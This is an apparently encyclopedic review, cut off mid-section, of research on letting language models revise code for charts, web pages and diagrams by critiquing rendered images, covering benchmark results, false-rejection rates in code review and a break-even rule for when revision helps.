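# Multimodal self-reflection for correcting LLM-generated code: when it helps and when it fails

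## Generating code, looking at the result and revising it

Multimodal self-reflection is a method for correcting code that produces visual output, such as a chart, web page, diagram or animation. A large language model writes the code, a computer runs it, and a model that accepts both images and text lists what is wrong with the resulting picture so that the first model can revise the code. The method exists because such code can run without errors and still draw the wrong thing. *PlotCraft* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 982 plotting tasks for testing language models, reproduces a figure that OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o drew when asked for a grid of charts. In the figure, the labels of a pie chart overlap, annotations run into a line plot, a legend hides data, and two whole charts occupy the same panel. The script still ran without an error, because Python allows one piece of text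 to be drawn over another.

Anyone who opens the picture can see the fault, so the obvious remedy is to let the model see the picture too. Commercial coding tools already do this. For interface work, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends that Claude write the code, take a screenshot, compare it with the intended design and revise the code. It tells developers to expect two or three rounds, each better than the last. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced a browser inside its coding tool for much the same purpose. Whether each round does improve the result is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the loop is set up.

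### The loop

The generator is the model that writes and revises the code. Running the code produces the render, which is the picture, page or animation the code describes. A critic then judges the render and names its faults. The critic is usually a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), but it can be an ordinary program. A round is one pass of rendering, criticism and revision.

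Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, write the loop down for edits to drawings in TikZ, a language for making diagrams inside LaTeX documents. Let cₜ be the program at round t. The critic V returns feedback on it, and the generator G writes the next version from the current program and that feedback:

fₜ = V(cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = G(cₜ, fₜ)

V renders the code and compares the picture with the user's request, and fₜ consists of a written criticism and a score. Reux and colleagues stop the loop when the score is perfect or after five rounds. They ask most of their critics for a score from 0 to 100 and divide it by 100, because in their trials models gave perfect marks more readily on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scale can evidently affect when the loop stops. Zhang and colleagues, who use a similar loop to generate training examples, require full marks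 for following the request and at least 6 out of 10 for quality, with no quality criterion scored zero. They discard any example that doesn't meet these thresholds within ten rounds.

The user cares about a different quantity, which Reux and colleagues call Q. It is the quality of the final program measured against the picture the user had in mind. No step of the loop computes Q, so the loop has only the critic's score and comments. Suppose a user asks for the teeth to be removed from a drawing of a shark, but the generator confuses two groups of coordinates and deletes the fins instead. A good critic reports that the teeth are still there and directs the generator to the right lines, while a poor one approves the drawing or criticizes the tail.

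### What new information the feedback brings

Kinds of feedback differ most in how much they add to what the generator already had when it wrote the code.

Sometimes the model gets no new information before it revises. It rereads its own program, comments on it and rewrites it, as in the first text-only refinement methods. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this *intrinsic* self-correction. Any gain has to come from rereading the code, and it is hard to tell what a drawing program will produce by reading it. When Reux and colleagues showed models the TikZ code for their shark without the picture, GPT-4 took it for a stylized landscape and Gemini 3 took it for a seagull.

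Execution feedback is the output of running a program, such as an error message, a log or a test result. For ordinary code, this can be nearly all the feedback needed. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) points out that when unit tests (small checks that compare a function's output with the right answer) specify the intended behaviour, running the code acts as a perfect verifier. Plotting requests rarely come with such tests, and of the four types of fault that *Simple Test-Time Refinement for Plot-to-Code Generation via Visual-Code Diagnostics* (2026) identifies in generated plots, only crashes reliably produce an error message. The other three are wrong data, such as an extra box or misplaced quartiles in a box plot; the wrong shape or colour for individual lines, dots or boxes; and errors in features of the whole figure, such as the axes, grid or title.

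A program can even finish without drawing anything. Shende and Camburn (2026), in *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation*, call this a silent failure. They detect it by checking whether the run produced a plot file and whether the code contains the commands that display a figure. These checks help, but they would not catch a GPT-5 script that Zhang and colleagues examine, in which an automatic layout setting clashed with a legend attached to the whole figure. The panels shrank to zero size, and the script produced a blank canvas.

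Visual feedback means giving the generator the rendered image or a critique based on it. Although the code, data and plotting library determine the image, a language model cannot reliably work out from the script how wide a label will be or whether it will overlap its neighbour. Rendering computes these details using font measurements and layout rules that the script does not contain. Zhang and colleagues fix crashes first, in a "debug cycle" that returns error messages until the script runs. In the "refine cycle" that follows, a vision model comments on matters such as overlap, chart type, colour and legibility. One image is not enough for an animation, so Shende and Camburn capture eight evenly spaced frames and send them to the critic with a list of physical criteria, such as that a wave should travel smoothly from left to right. The critic marks each criterion as passed, failed or uncertain.

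In those cases the critic can compare the picture only with words. Some tasks also supply a reference image that the code is meant to reproduce. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of code generation from visual material, defines this task, reference-based refinement, as producing a better program from a reference image, an instruction or constraint, and a flawed draft. In everyday work, the reference image might be a designer's mock-up of a web page. One of the critics that Reux and colleagues test returns only a number, which measures how closely the new drawing resembles drawings that human annotators had already rated perfect. This critic is useful for finding out how much accurate scoring would help. But because it has access to drawings already judged correct, a gain in that setting is no evidence that a model can improve a chart when no target exists, as is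 the case for most people who ask for one.

### Self-critique and outside critique

Self-reflection, taken literally, means that a model criticizes and revises its own output. The literature defines it more loosely. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* counts feedback from a stronger model as a source of "self-correction", along with feedback from search engines, code executors and humans.

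The plotting agent in Yang's *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (2026) is literally self-reflective, because a single model expands the request, writes the script, fixes the crashes and criticizes the figure. Shende and Camburn likewise have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the animation code and judge the frames. In Sansford's *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), a vision-language model criticizes web pages that a different model coded. Reux and colleagues use both arrangements, with the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B criticizing its own drawings in one and Google's Gemini 3 Flash criticizing them in the other.

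The choice of critic affects how to interpret a result. If Gemini tells a weaker model what is wrong with a drawing and the drawing gets better, some of the gain may come from Gemini's own ability, and one could have asked Gemini for the drawing in the first place. Self-critique avoids this problem, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of language used as feedback, names circularity as its primary challenge. The critic may share the generator's blind spots, and if an error comes from missing knowledge, asking the model again will not supply it. An image reduces the circularity somewhat because it is evidence from outside the model, though the same model still has to interpret it.

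An intermediate option is a "verifier subagent", which Anthropic distinguishes from the model's ongoing self-check. It is a copy of the model that starts with an empty context once the work seems finished, so that the assumptions behind the code don't bias its verdict. The copy still has the same abilities and presumably the same weaknesses in visual perception.

### The oracle problem

Software testers call whatever decides if a program's output is correct an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that should return true for leap years and returns false for 1900. That output is correct because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, but the oracle must get this rule from somewhere to confirm it.

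No such rule exists for most pictures. The difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct without an authoritative reference is called the oracle problem, which Barr and colleagues surveyed in 2015. A request like "make the green box smaller and put it level with the yellow one" has too many acceptable answers to list. Shende and Camburn describe an "oracle gap" in physics animations, where a wave simulation may run without errors but show interference patterns that no real wave would make.

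Maintainers of plotting libraries have found partial ways around this. According to *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Data Visualization Libraries* (2025), their tests compare a new figure with a stored image known to be good, or draw two figures that should look the same, for example after an equivalent change to the data, and check that they match. Both methods need a second image that somebody trusts, which a user who wants a new chart does not have.

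It is tempting to write a test for the particular fault instead, and overlap looks like an easy case, since a program can compare the rectangles that enclose two labels. *CocoaBench* (2026), a collection of tasks for AI agents, records what happened when OpenAI's Codex tried it. The task was to find the smallest width, in steps of 100 pixels, at which the labels of a chart no longer visibly overlapped. Codex asked the browser for the enclosing rectangles, which went on intersecting after the letters themselves had separated, and it answered 1,200 pixels. The picture was already clear at 800. A rectangle is a stand-in for the ink, and here the stand-in was stricter than the eye. (Codex could have looked at the render. It trusted the measurement.)

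So a model looking at an image usually has to judge appearance. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written by AI agents and includes a table of its checks. System tests and game tests return results a program can read, but for the graphical battle screen the agent just looks at the image. The same account calls a false pass the most dangerous output a check can give, because the agent trusts it. In a revision loop, this error is a false acceptance, where the critic passes a faulty picture, the loop stops, and the fault remains. A false rejection sends a correct picture back for unnecessary changes. A critic can also be right that something is wrong but describe it too vaguely for the generator to act on, which is why Reux and colleagues treat the quality of the feedback separately from the accuracy of the verdict.

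### How studies score the pictures

Researchers face the same problem as the critic when they want to know whether revision worked, and every measure they use leaves something out.

The render success rate is the share of programs that run and produce an image. It is objective and easy to compute, but the figure with the colliding labels counts as a success. It also affects other measures. A loop that fixes crashed scripts raises the average score of the whole set even if no existing figure looks any better, and the size of the increase depends on the score given to a missing figure. Yang notes that the original evaluator for MatPlotBench, a widely used set of 100 plotting tasks, could give a missing figure a small positive score because it substituted an empty image.

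When a reference exists, a study can measure how closely the output matches it. Comparing code is a poor guide, since two quite different programs can draw the same chart and a tiny edit can ruin one, but studies can also compare the rendered images. Some image measures, such as SSIM, compare local patterns of brightness and contrast; others, such as LPIPS, CLIP and DINO scores, compare features that a neural network extracts from each image. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *ChartJudgeBench* that these measures mostly register global resemblance, while the errors that make a chart wrong tend to be small and local, such as one bar of the wrong height, which changes few pixels. Zhao and colleagues add that a single image cannot show some faults, such as buttons that do nothing on a web page that matches its target exactly. When the request leaves room for choice, similarity can also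 undervalue a chart that satisfies every instruction but looks unlike the reference. Yang therefore reports separate scores for resemblance and compliance with the request.

Compliance is now usually scored by a judge, a vision-language model outside the loop that applies a written scheme. In *RealChart2Code* (2026), for example, a chart earns 2 points for visual clarity if no overlap affects reading, 1 if the overlap is minor and touches only one or two unimportant elements, and 0 if a title covers data or axis labels run into each other. The scheme specifies gaps of at least 3 to 5 pixels between certain elements, which the judge has to estimate visually. A more serious problem is that the judge and the critic are both vision-language models. If both miss collisions, a loop can leave every collision in place and still score well. If they are the same model or closely related, revision may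 move the picture towards what that model scores highly without making it more correct.

Human ratings are the closest thing to a final authority. Reux and colleagues showed annotators the original drawing, the instruction and the edited drawing, and asked them to rate how well the edit followed the instruction from 1 (not applied at all) to 5 (perfectly applied). Only a 5 counted as a perfect edit. Eight people gave more than four thousand distinct ratings, though most drawings had a single rater, and the cost of this work was the main reason the study covers only two models. Human raters can also miss errors. For example, someone who sees a bar chart but not the table behind it cannot tell if the bars are the wrong height.

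## Critiquing code without seeing what it renders

Most of what researchers know about self-correction comes from text and ordinary code, where the critic has no image to examine and reads only the program or, at best, a log of its execution. Four methods from spring 2023 established the basic approach, and they differ mainly in the feedback the model gets between drafts.

### Four methods from 2023

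*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model throughout, with no outside feedback. One prompt asks the model for an answer, another for comments on that answer, and a third for a revision based on the comments, for up to four rounds. The prompts include example comments that name a place in the output and a change to make there. Given a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, for instance, the model comments that this is slow and substitutes the formula N(N+1)/2. With GPT-4, the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and a score for readable code rose from 27.4 to 56.2. The readability score is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 also computed it, as the share of variables with fitting names, and better names are an obvious change for a model to make when asked for readable code.

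On school mathematics, the same procedure moved GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on those problems amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimization by hand and attributed nearly all of them to the feedback, which pointed to the wrong place in 33% of the failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the remaining 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it badly.

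*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 feedback from unit tests. For each programming problem, the model writes up to six tests and runs its program against them. When a test fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and keeps it for the next attempt. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to the quality of the tests. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Because the loop ends when a program passes, these errors were not corrected.

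Shinn and colleagues also tested the method's parts separately on 50 hard problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of these unaided and 68% with the whole method. Its score stayed at 60% with tests but no written reflection, and dropped to 52% with reflection but no tests. Without tests, the model had no way to determine when a program was already right, so it made what they call "harmful edits".

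In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models explain their code line by line and compare the explanation with the request. Where unit tests existed, the model also received their results. On a task of translating C++ functions into Python, tests and explanations together raised GPT-4's score from 77.3% to 90.4%. Without running the tests, GPT-4 reached 78.4% at best, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 89.1%. Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for code, fell from 61.4% to 57.6% on MBPP when its only feedback was its own verdict of right or wrong, but reached 66.2% when it first wrote out an imagined execution of the program step by step. Rereading code can therefore help, but the gain is small and depends a lot on the model and the prompt. Shinn and colleagues object that the larger gains depend on ground-truth tests, and on the translation task the model did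 see all ten tests for each function.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model consult a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for programs that solve mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, revision with the interpreter raised the accuracy of ChatGPT's programs from 72.5% to 78.2%. Revision without the interpreter reached 77.0%, so the interpreter added 1.2 points. Accuracy rose another 5.7 points, to 83.9%, when Gou and colleagues let the model revise only the answers that were in fact wrong. For the older model text-davinci-003, revision with the interpreter lowered accuracy on a different set of word problems from 84.0% to 80.7%.

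### The objection of Huang and colleagues

In October 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and colleagues, turned that last comparison into a general objection. Several methods had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, which prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Real users don't have an answer key. With the key, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Even random guessing would improve this way, since the guesser could choose again whenever it was wrong. Without the key, one round of self-correction lowered the same model's score from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two.

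When GPT-3.5 tried to correct its own answers to GSM8K math problems, it kept the original answer about three-quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct, and that the key to successful self-correction is preventing them from changing correct answers to incorrect ones.

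Some of the damage probably came from the wording. The prompt in the paper's worked examples instructs the model to review its answer and "find problems" with it, which presupposes that there are some. With a prompt saying that the answer might be correct or incorrect, GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, then rose to 90.0%, a much smaller loss.

Huang and colleagues also found that an apparent gain can come from a poor first prompt. One Self-Refine task asks for text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, and refinement had raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44% to 67%. The original request did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them. Once Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first draft scored 81.8%, and refinement lowered it to 75.1%. Tests of a visual loop can have the same problem. If only the critic's prompt mentions overlapping labels, adding a sentence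 about them to the original request may produce part of the improvement without the loop.

In their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and colleagues extended this criticism to the wider literature. They argued that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations had made self-correction look better than it was, but accepted that it can work with reliable feedback, such as the result of running code. Neither critique shows that a model can never improve its own code by rereading it. Huang and colleagues tested models that are now three years old on reasoning questions. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues asked a separate question about code, which was whether revision beats fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

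### Later results on both sides

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is the most favourable broad comparison since then. It covers a range of correction methods on seven datasets, with models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over methods and models, self-correction added 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 5.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Some of the GPQA gain may have come from fixing something other than weak reasoning, perhaps the format of the answers. GPQA questions normally offer four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet the average before correction was 18.6%.

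HumanEval was the only programming dataset in the comparison, and the average score on it rose by 1.09 points, from 72.71% to 73.80%. Tie and colleagues sampled about 100 problems from each dataset, so this is roughly one extra problem solved per model. A method that has the model criticize and improve its own output lost 5.25 points, while one that looks up outside evidence gained 4.64. Self-Refine, Reflexion and CRITIC have no HumanEval results. On the six other datasets, Reflexion lost 10 to 19 points on five when run without external tools, but gained on all six with them.

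Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, offer a reason for such uneven results. They had five models review their own answers, without outside feedback, on tasks whose answers vary in how easy they are to check. The satisfiability problem, which involves finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is at the easy-to-check extreme. Solutions are hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. On this task, a second look raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. No model turned a right answer into a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases.

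On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same Haiku model corrected 12.75% of all items but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell by half a percentage point. Across the roughly 23 kinds of question in that benchmark, the gain from self-correction tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), although other language models rated how checkable the answers were. Stav and colleagues did not test code. Checking a program by reading it seems harder than substituting values into a formula, because the reader has to work out what the program will do.

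*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three skills involved in judging an answer: noticing that it is wrong, finding the faulty step and producing a right answer. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its own errors and corrected 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10.1% but corrected 29.1%, apparently by solving the problems again and happening to get them right. A high detection rate alone means little, because a model that calls every answer wrong would flag 100% of its errors. Li tested only wrong answers, so the study doesn't measure the harm self-correction does to right ones.

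When Li gave the models their own guesses about where the error lay, GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected roughly half as many errors as before, so a wrong diagnosis can apparently be worse than none. Li writes that such hints hurt all three models, but the reported counts show DeepSeek-Chat improving from 5 corrections to 8. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the evidence is weak either way. The small sample also limits the support for Li's suggestion that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misreading the problem, which are hard to fix on review.

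In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) show more clearly how much a correct diagnosis from outside can add. They planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions, many about software, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of only the inactive ones. When told only to improve the answer, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted errors and the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7%. With feedback like a user might give, the rates rose to 95.6% and 77.9%. The smaller model could make many repairs that it could not have identified by itself.

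### A replication with current models

None of the studies above measures how a current model handles both incorrect and correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) measures both. It repeats an experiment by Jin and Chen, who had reported that models reject far more correct programs when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix.

Farrag tested six models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 and Qwen 3.8. Each model read a written requirement and a short Python or Java program, then judged whether the program met the requirement. One prompt asked for only a verdict, another for a verdict and an explanation, and the fullest also asked for a corrected program. After an audit of the labels, the set contained 1,036 programs, 424 correct and 612 buggy. They came from HumanEval and its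 Java translations, MBPP, and QuixBugs, a collection of classic algorithms with small bugs. The models therefore reviewed benchmark programs rather than their own drafts.

In one review, the procedure worked as intended on a faulty greatest common divisor function from QuixBugs. Claude Haiku traced the function with inputs 35 and 21, for which it repeatedly calls itself with 14 and 21, without end. Haiku's fix moved the remainder to the other argument, and the repaired function passed the tests.

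When asked only for a verdict, the six models together rejected 10.6% of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation as well raised this to 14.0%, and also asking for a fix raised it to 16.0%. Farrag compared each model with itself on the same programs and estimated the full increase at 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 6.7. The models accepted nearly the same share of buggy programs either way, 1.0% with the verdict-only prompt and 0.8% with the full one. Farrag suggests that models may make needless edits because they tend to go along with the premise of a request, and a request for a fix implies a fault. The prompt that told GPT-3.5 to find problems raises much the same concern.

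Individual models varied widely around the average. Under the full prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Stronger models in the same family rejected fewer correct programs: Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% and Haiku 18.6%, while Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4% and Qwen 3.8 Flash 18.4%. Farrag also mentions Mahmud's *RTLReview-Bench* (2026), in which twelve current models reviewed code for digital circuits and rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules.

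When models rightly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug, according to other models acting as judges, and 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the tests. That pass rate was 85.1% on the tasks with the most demanding test suites. But of the 406 edits to already correct programs that Farrag could extract, 71 (17.5%) broke the program. Fifty failed the tests, and another 21 did not run, mostly because the edit had changed a method's name or return type.

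Running the code helped less than one might expect. When Farrag showed the models what the program returned for the examples in the requirement, false rejection fell by 1.5 points, and after the labels were corrected further, chance could explain the drop. The examples are few and simple, and correct programs generally pass them, but so do some buggy ones. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review the HumanEval programs with permission to execute them. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). The agent issued commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so a successful run was no evidence that the original was broken.

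### How faulty labels inflated the error rates

Jin and Chen's five models had rejected far more of the programs labeled correct, averaging 41.9% when they gave only a verdict and 60.7% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. But some of those programs were actually incorrect, and Farrag's audit found several faults in the labels that the experiment relied on.

The most obvious problem is in the MBPP tests. Each one defines a function containing three checks but never calls it, so every program that loaded counted as passing, including all 533 labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag called the checks, 507 of the supposedly correct programs passed and none of the buggy ones did. The 533 entries also came from only 91 distinct tasks, so each "correct" program appeared about six times. Eight of these programs were defective, and they accounted for 46 entries. A critic that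 spotted the defect each time would have been scored as making 46 false rejections.

Stronger tests removed those cases but not all the defects. Farrag next looked for counterexamples, mainly among programs that at least one model had rejected, and found 79 more defective programs that had passed the audit. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, the reference solution returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A systematic check of the rejected programs found 39 of these defects. In 29 of them, a model had already identified the actual fault, but the scoring had counted its correct diagnosis as a mistake.

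With the labels corrected, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% when also giving an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low because the search for wrong labels concentrated on rejected programs, so defective programs that every model accepted may still count as correct. The rates also depend on what counts as a correct solution to a short exercise. If programs that fail only at the limits of a number format still count as correct, the rates become 5.0% and 8.7%.

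Bad labels do not explain all of the difference from Jin and Chen's results. Farrag's models rejected 14.9% and 20.3% of the original programs, faults included, under the original scoring, about a third of the earlier rates. The models, sampling settings and system prompts all changed between the two studies, and the data cannot separate their effects.

The correction also raises the failure rate for edits to correct programs, because many of the "harmless" edits had repaired programs wrongly labeled correct. Among the programs still counted as correct, 35 of 121 edits (28.9%) failed or did not run, up from 17.5% before the correction.

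### The break-even rule

These rates make it possible to work out when automatic revision helps. Suppose that a critic reviews every first draft and that each rejected draft gives way to the proposed fix. Let p be the share of first drafts that are correct. Revision gains something when a draft is wrong, the critic detects it and the fix works. It loses something when a draft is right, the critic rejects it anyway and the edit breaks it. The net change in the share of correct programs is therefore

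net change = (1 − p) × detection × fix rate − p × false rejection × break rate

Detection is 1 minus the false acceptance rate, or 0.992 in Farrag's experiment with the full prompt. Taking the other audited figures and a generator that is right 90% of the time,

net change = 0.1 × 0.992 × 0.931 − 0.9 × 0.160 × 0.175 = 0.092 − 0.025 = 0.067

Accuracy would rise from 90% to about 96.7%. In this example, the critic rejects more correct programs than buggy ones (14.4 versus 9.9 per hundred drafts), but revision still helps because most of the unnecessary edits don't break working code.

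Setting the net change to zero gives the break-even point:

p = (detection × fix rate) / (detection × fix rate + false rejection × break rate)

With the same figures, the break-even value of p is 0.924 / (0.924 + 0.028), or about 0.97. Above that, revision does more harm than good. This means revision helps as long as there is more than one wrong draft for every 33 right ones. A better generator raises p, which leaves the critic fewer wrong drafts to fix and more right ones to break, so a critic that improved last year's model's code can make this year's worse.

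The two products that matter are the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs and the share of right drafts that it breaks. The table applies the rule to several pairs. The row for 59% false rejection uses the worst rate in Mahmud's benchmark and takes its other rates from Farrag. The two rows from Tie and colleagues cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to reasoning questions, and the last row is hypothetical.

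| Source of the rates | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Net change at p = 0.9 | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag, audited labels | 92.4% | 2.8% | +6.7 points | 0.97 |
| Same, corrected labels | 92.4% | 1.7% | +7.7 points | 0.98 |
| Same, audited labels, fixes on the strongest tests | 84.4% | 2.8% | +5.9 points | 0.97 |
| Same, audited labels, 59% false rejection | 92.4% | 10.3% | −0.1 points | 0.90 |
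| Tie and colleagues, outside evidence | 47.1% | 4.5% | +0.7 points | 0.91 |
| Tie and colleagues, self-written checking questions | 40.8% | 7.5% | −2.7 points | 0.84 |
| Detection and fix rate both 50%, other rates audited | 25.0% | 2.8% | 0.0 points | 0.90 |

Correcting the labels changes the result very little, because it lowers false rejection but raises the break rate. Weaker repair matters far more. If a critic caught half of the bugs and the generator fixed half of those, a generator that was already 90% accurate would gain nothing.

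Farrag's programs are an easy case in this respect. They are short and self-contained, each comes with a written requirement, and most of the buggy ones contain a small planted change to a program that otherwise works. A model's own first draft may instead be wrong because the model misunderstood the request, and the same misunderstanding is then likely to affect its review. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar link between repairing errors and judging repairs. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash picked the properly repaired answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could repair the error unaided, but only 72.2% where it had needed feedback. If the errors that remain get harder as generators improve, detection and fix rates will fall while p rises, and the break-even point will fall toward p.

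When ordinary code has trustworthy tests, the loop can keep the old program whenever the new one fails them, which brings the break rate close to zero and makes revision safe at almost any p. Chart requests seldom come with such tests. A critic that reads only the chart's script also has to catch faults that are not visible in the script, such as a legend that covers three data points, and its detection rate for those faults could be far below 99%.

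## What the critic is shown

A critic that can see the rendered image doesn't have to infer from the code where a legend will land. Depending on the system, the critic may get the finished image alone, the finished image next to a target, a half-finished drawing, a series of screenshots from a running program, or a list of measurements with no image. Each input exposes some faults and hides others. In two of the experiments below, the same model's revisions were worse than its first draft with one form of feedback and better with another.

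### The finished image

The simplest arrangement gives the critic the user's request and the finished image. *MatPlotAgent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), published with the MatPlotBench tasks, describes an early system of this kind for charts. A code model such as GPT-4 expands the request into step-by-step instructions, writes a script and gets up to three attempts to fix crashes. GPT-4V, a vision model, then receives the request and the draft plot and suggests improvements, and the code model revises the script. The critic is never shown the correct figure, and someone asking for a new chart wouldn't have one either.

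When GPT-4 wrote the script directly, its figures scored 48.86 out of 100. The expanded instructions and crash fixing raised the score to 53.44, and visual feedback raised it to 61.16. Visual feedback therefore accounted for 7.7 of the 12.3 points gained with GPT-4, and 5.9 of the 9.5 gained with GPT-3.5. In one example, the revision made the first draft's jumbled text legible. CodeLlama-34B did worse with the whole system, falling from 16.54 to 14.18.

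The size of the gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4V also scored the figures. With Google's Gemini Pro Vision as the critic, GPT-4 reached 56.73, only 3.3 points above its score without visual feedback. Gemini may have been a weaker critic, or GPT-4V may have given higher scores to figures revised on its own advice, although its scores correlated with human ratings (above 0.8). On the plotting tasks of another benchmark, Qwen-Agent, visual feedback raised GPT-4's accuracy from 66.3% to 70.5%, a smaller gain than with GPT-4V on the first benchmark.

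A finished image is good evidence of overlap, illegible text or a missing legend. The prompt also instructs GPT-4V to check the figure against the data, but GPT-4V can do so only if the request includes the data.

### The image beside a reference

A critic given a reference image can look for differences between it and an image of the output. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 484 real web pages. The model first wrote code from a screenshot of each page and the text extracted from that page. It then received a self-revision prompt containing the original screenshot, a screenshot of its own page and its code, with an instruction to make the page look more like the original. The model had to compare the images and repair the code in a single reply.

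The gains were small. On a measure of how many of the original page's elements the copy reproduces, weighted by size, GPT-4V rose from 87.6 to 88.8 and Claude 3 Opus from 89.8 to 90.3. Claude's score for the position of those elements rose more, from 75.9 to 78.1. But Claude had already scored 90.2 and 77.9 when it worked from the screenshot alone, so revision mostly recovered what it had lost when given the extracted text. GPT-4o's revised pages also scored slightly below the pages it wrote directly. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision did not benefit, and some small open models did much worse, with DeepSeek-VL-7B falling from 66.1 to 30.1. Si and colleagues suggest that finding the differences between two screenshots and carrying them over into code takes more ability than copying text into the right place.

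*METAL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits that job into steps for charts. A visual critic receives one image with the reference chart on the left and the generated chart on the right. It comments only on the aspect that scored lowest on automatic checks of text, colour and overall similarity. A code critic reads the script and the visual critique, then inserts "TODO" comments above the lines that need to change. A third prompt tells the model to make those changes. Only the visual critic sees the charts. In one example, the first round corrected the scale of the vertical axis and restored missing annotations, and the second corrected the colours.

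GPT-4o averaged 81.26 on ChartMimic, a set of 1,000 charts of the kind found in scientific papers, when it wrote the code directly. With METAL and up to five rounds it averaged 86.46, while picking the best of five fresh drafts gave 82.32. Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Critics | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (direct prompting) | 81.26 |
| One critic for both image and code | 80.86 |
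| Code critic only | 82.96 |
| Visual critic only | 84.31 |
| Separate visual and code critics | 86.46 |

A single critic that handled both the image and the code did slightly worse than no critic. Li and colleagues suggest that the longer combined prompt overwhelms the model, and that judging a picture and reading code require different kinds of attention. Splitting the work may also help simply because METAL uses a separate call to find the code behind each visual problem, whereas the combined critic has to do this in the same reply as its visual criticism. *PlotGen* (2025) divides the criticism differently, with separate agents for numerical accuracy, text labels and appearance.

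Instructions can keep the critic from reporting a fault as effectively as a bad image can. METAL's prompt tells the visual critic to mention only elements that the reference has and the generated chart lacks, so the critic should not report a title that the generator added and the reference doesn't have.

Software can also compare the two images before the critic looks. A difference map subtracts one image from the other, pixel by pixel, so that matching areas turn black and mismatches stand out. *The Layout Maestro* describes how web developers can do this by hand, laying a design over a screenshot of the finished page and switching the image editor to "difference" mode. This helps reveal a logo that is too small or an icon that is off centre. The map shows where two images differ but not why. If a page's header is ten pixels too tall, everything below it moves down and shows up as a mismatch,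 although only the header is wrong.

### Screenshots of the program in use

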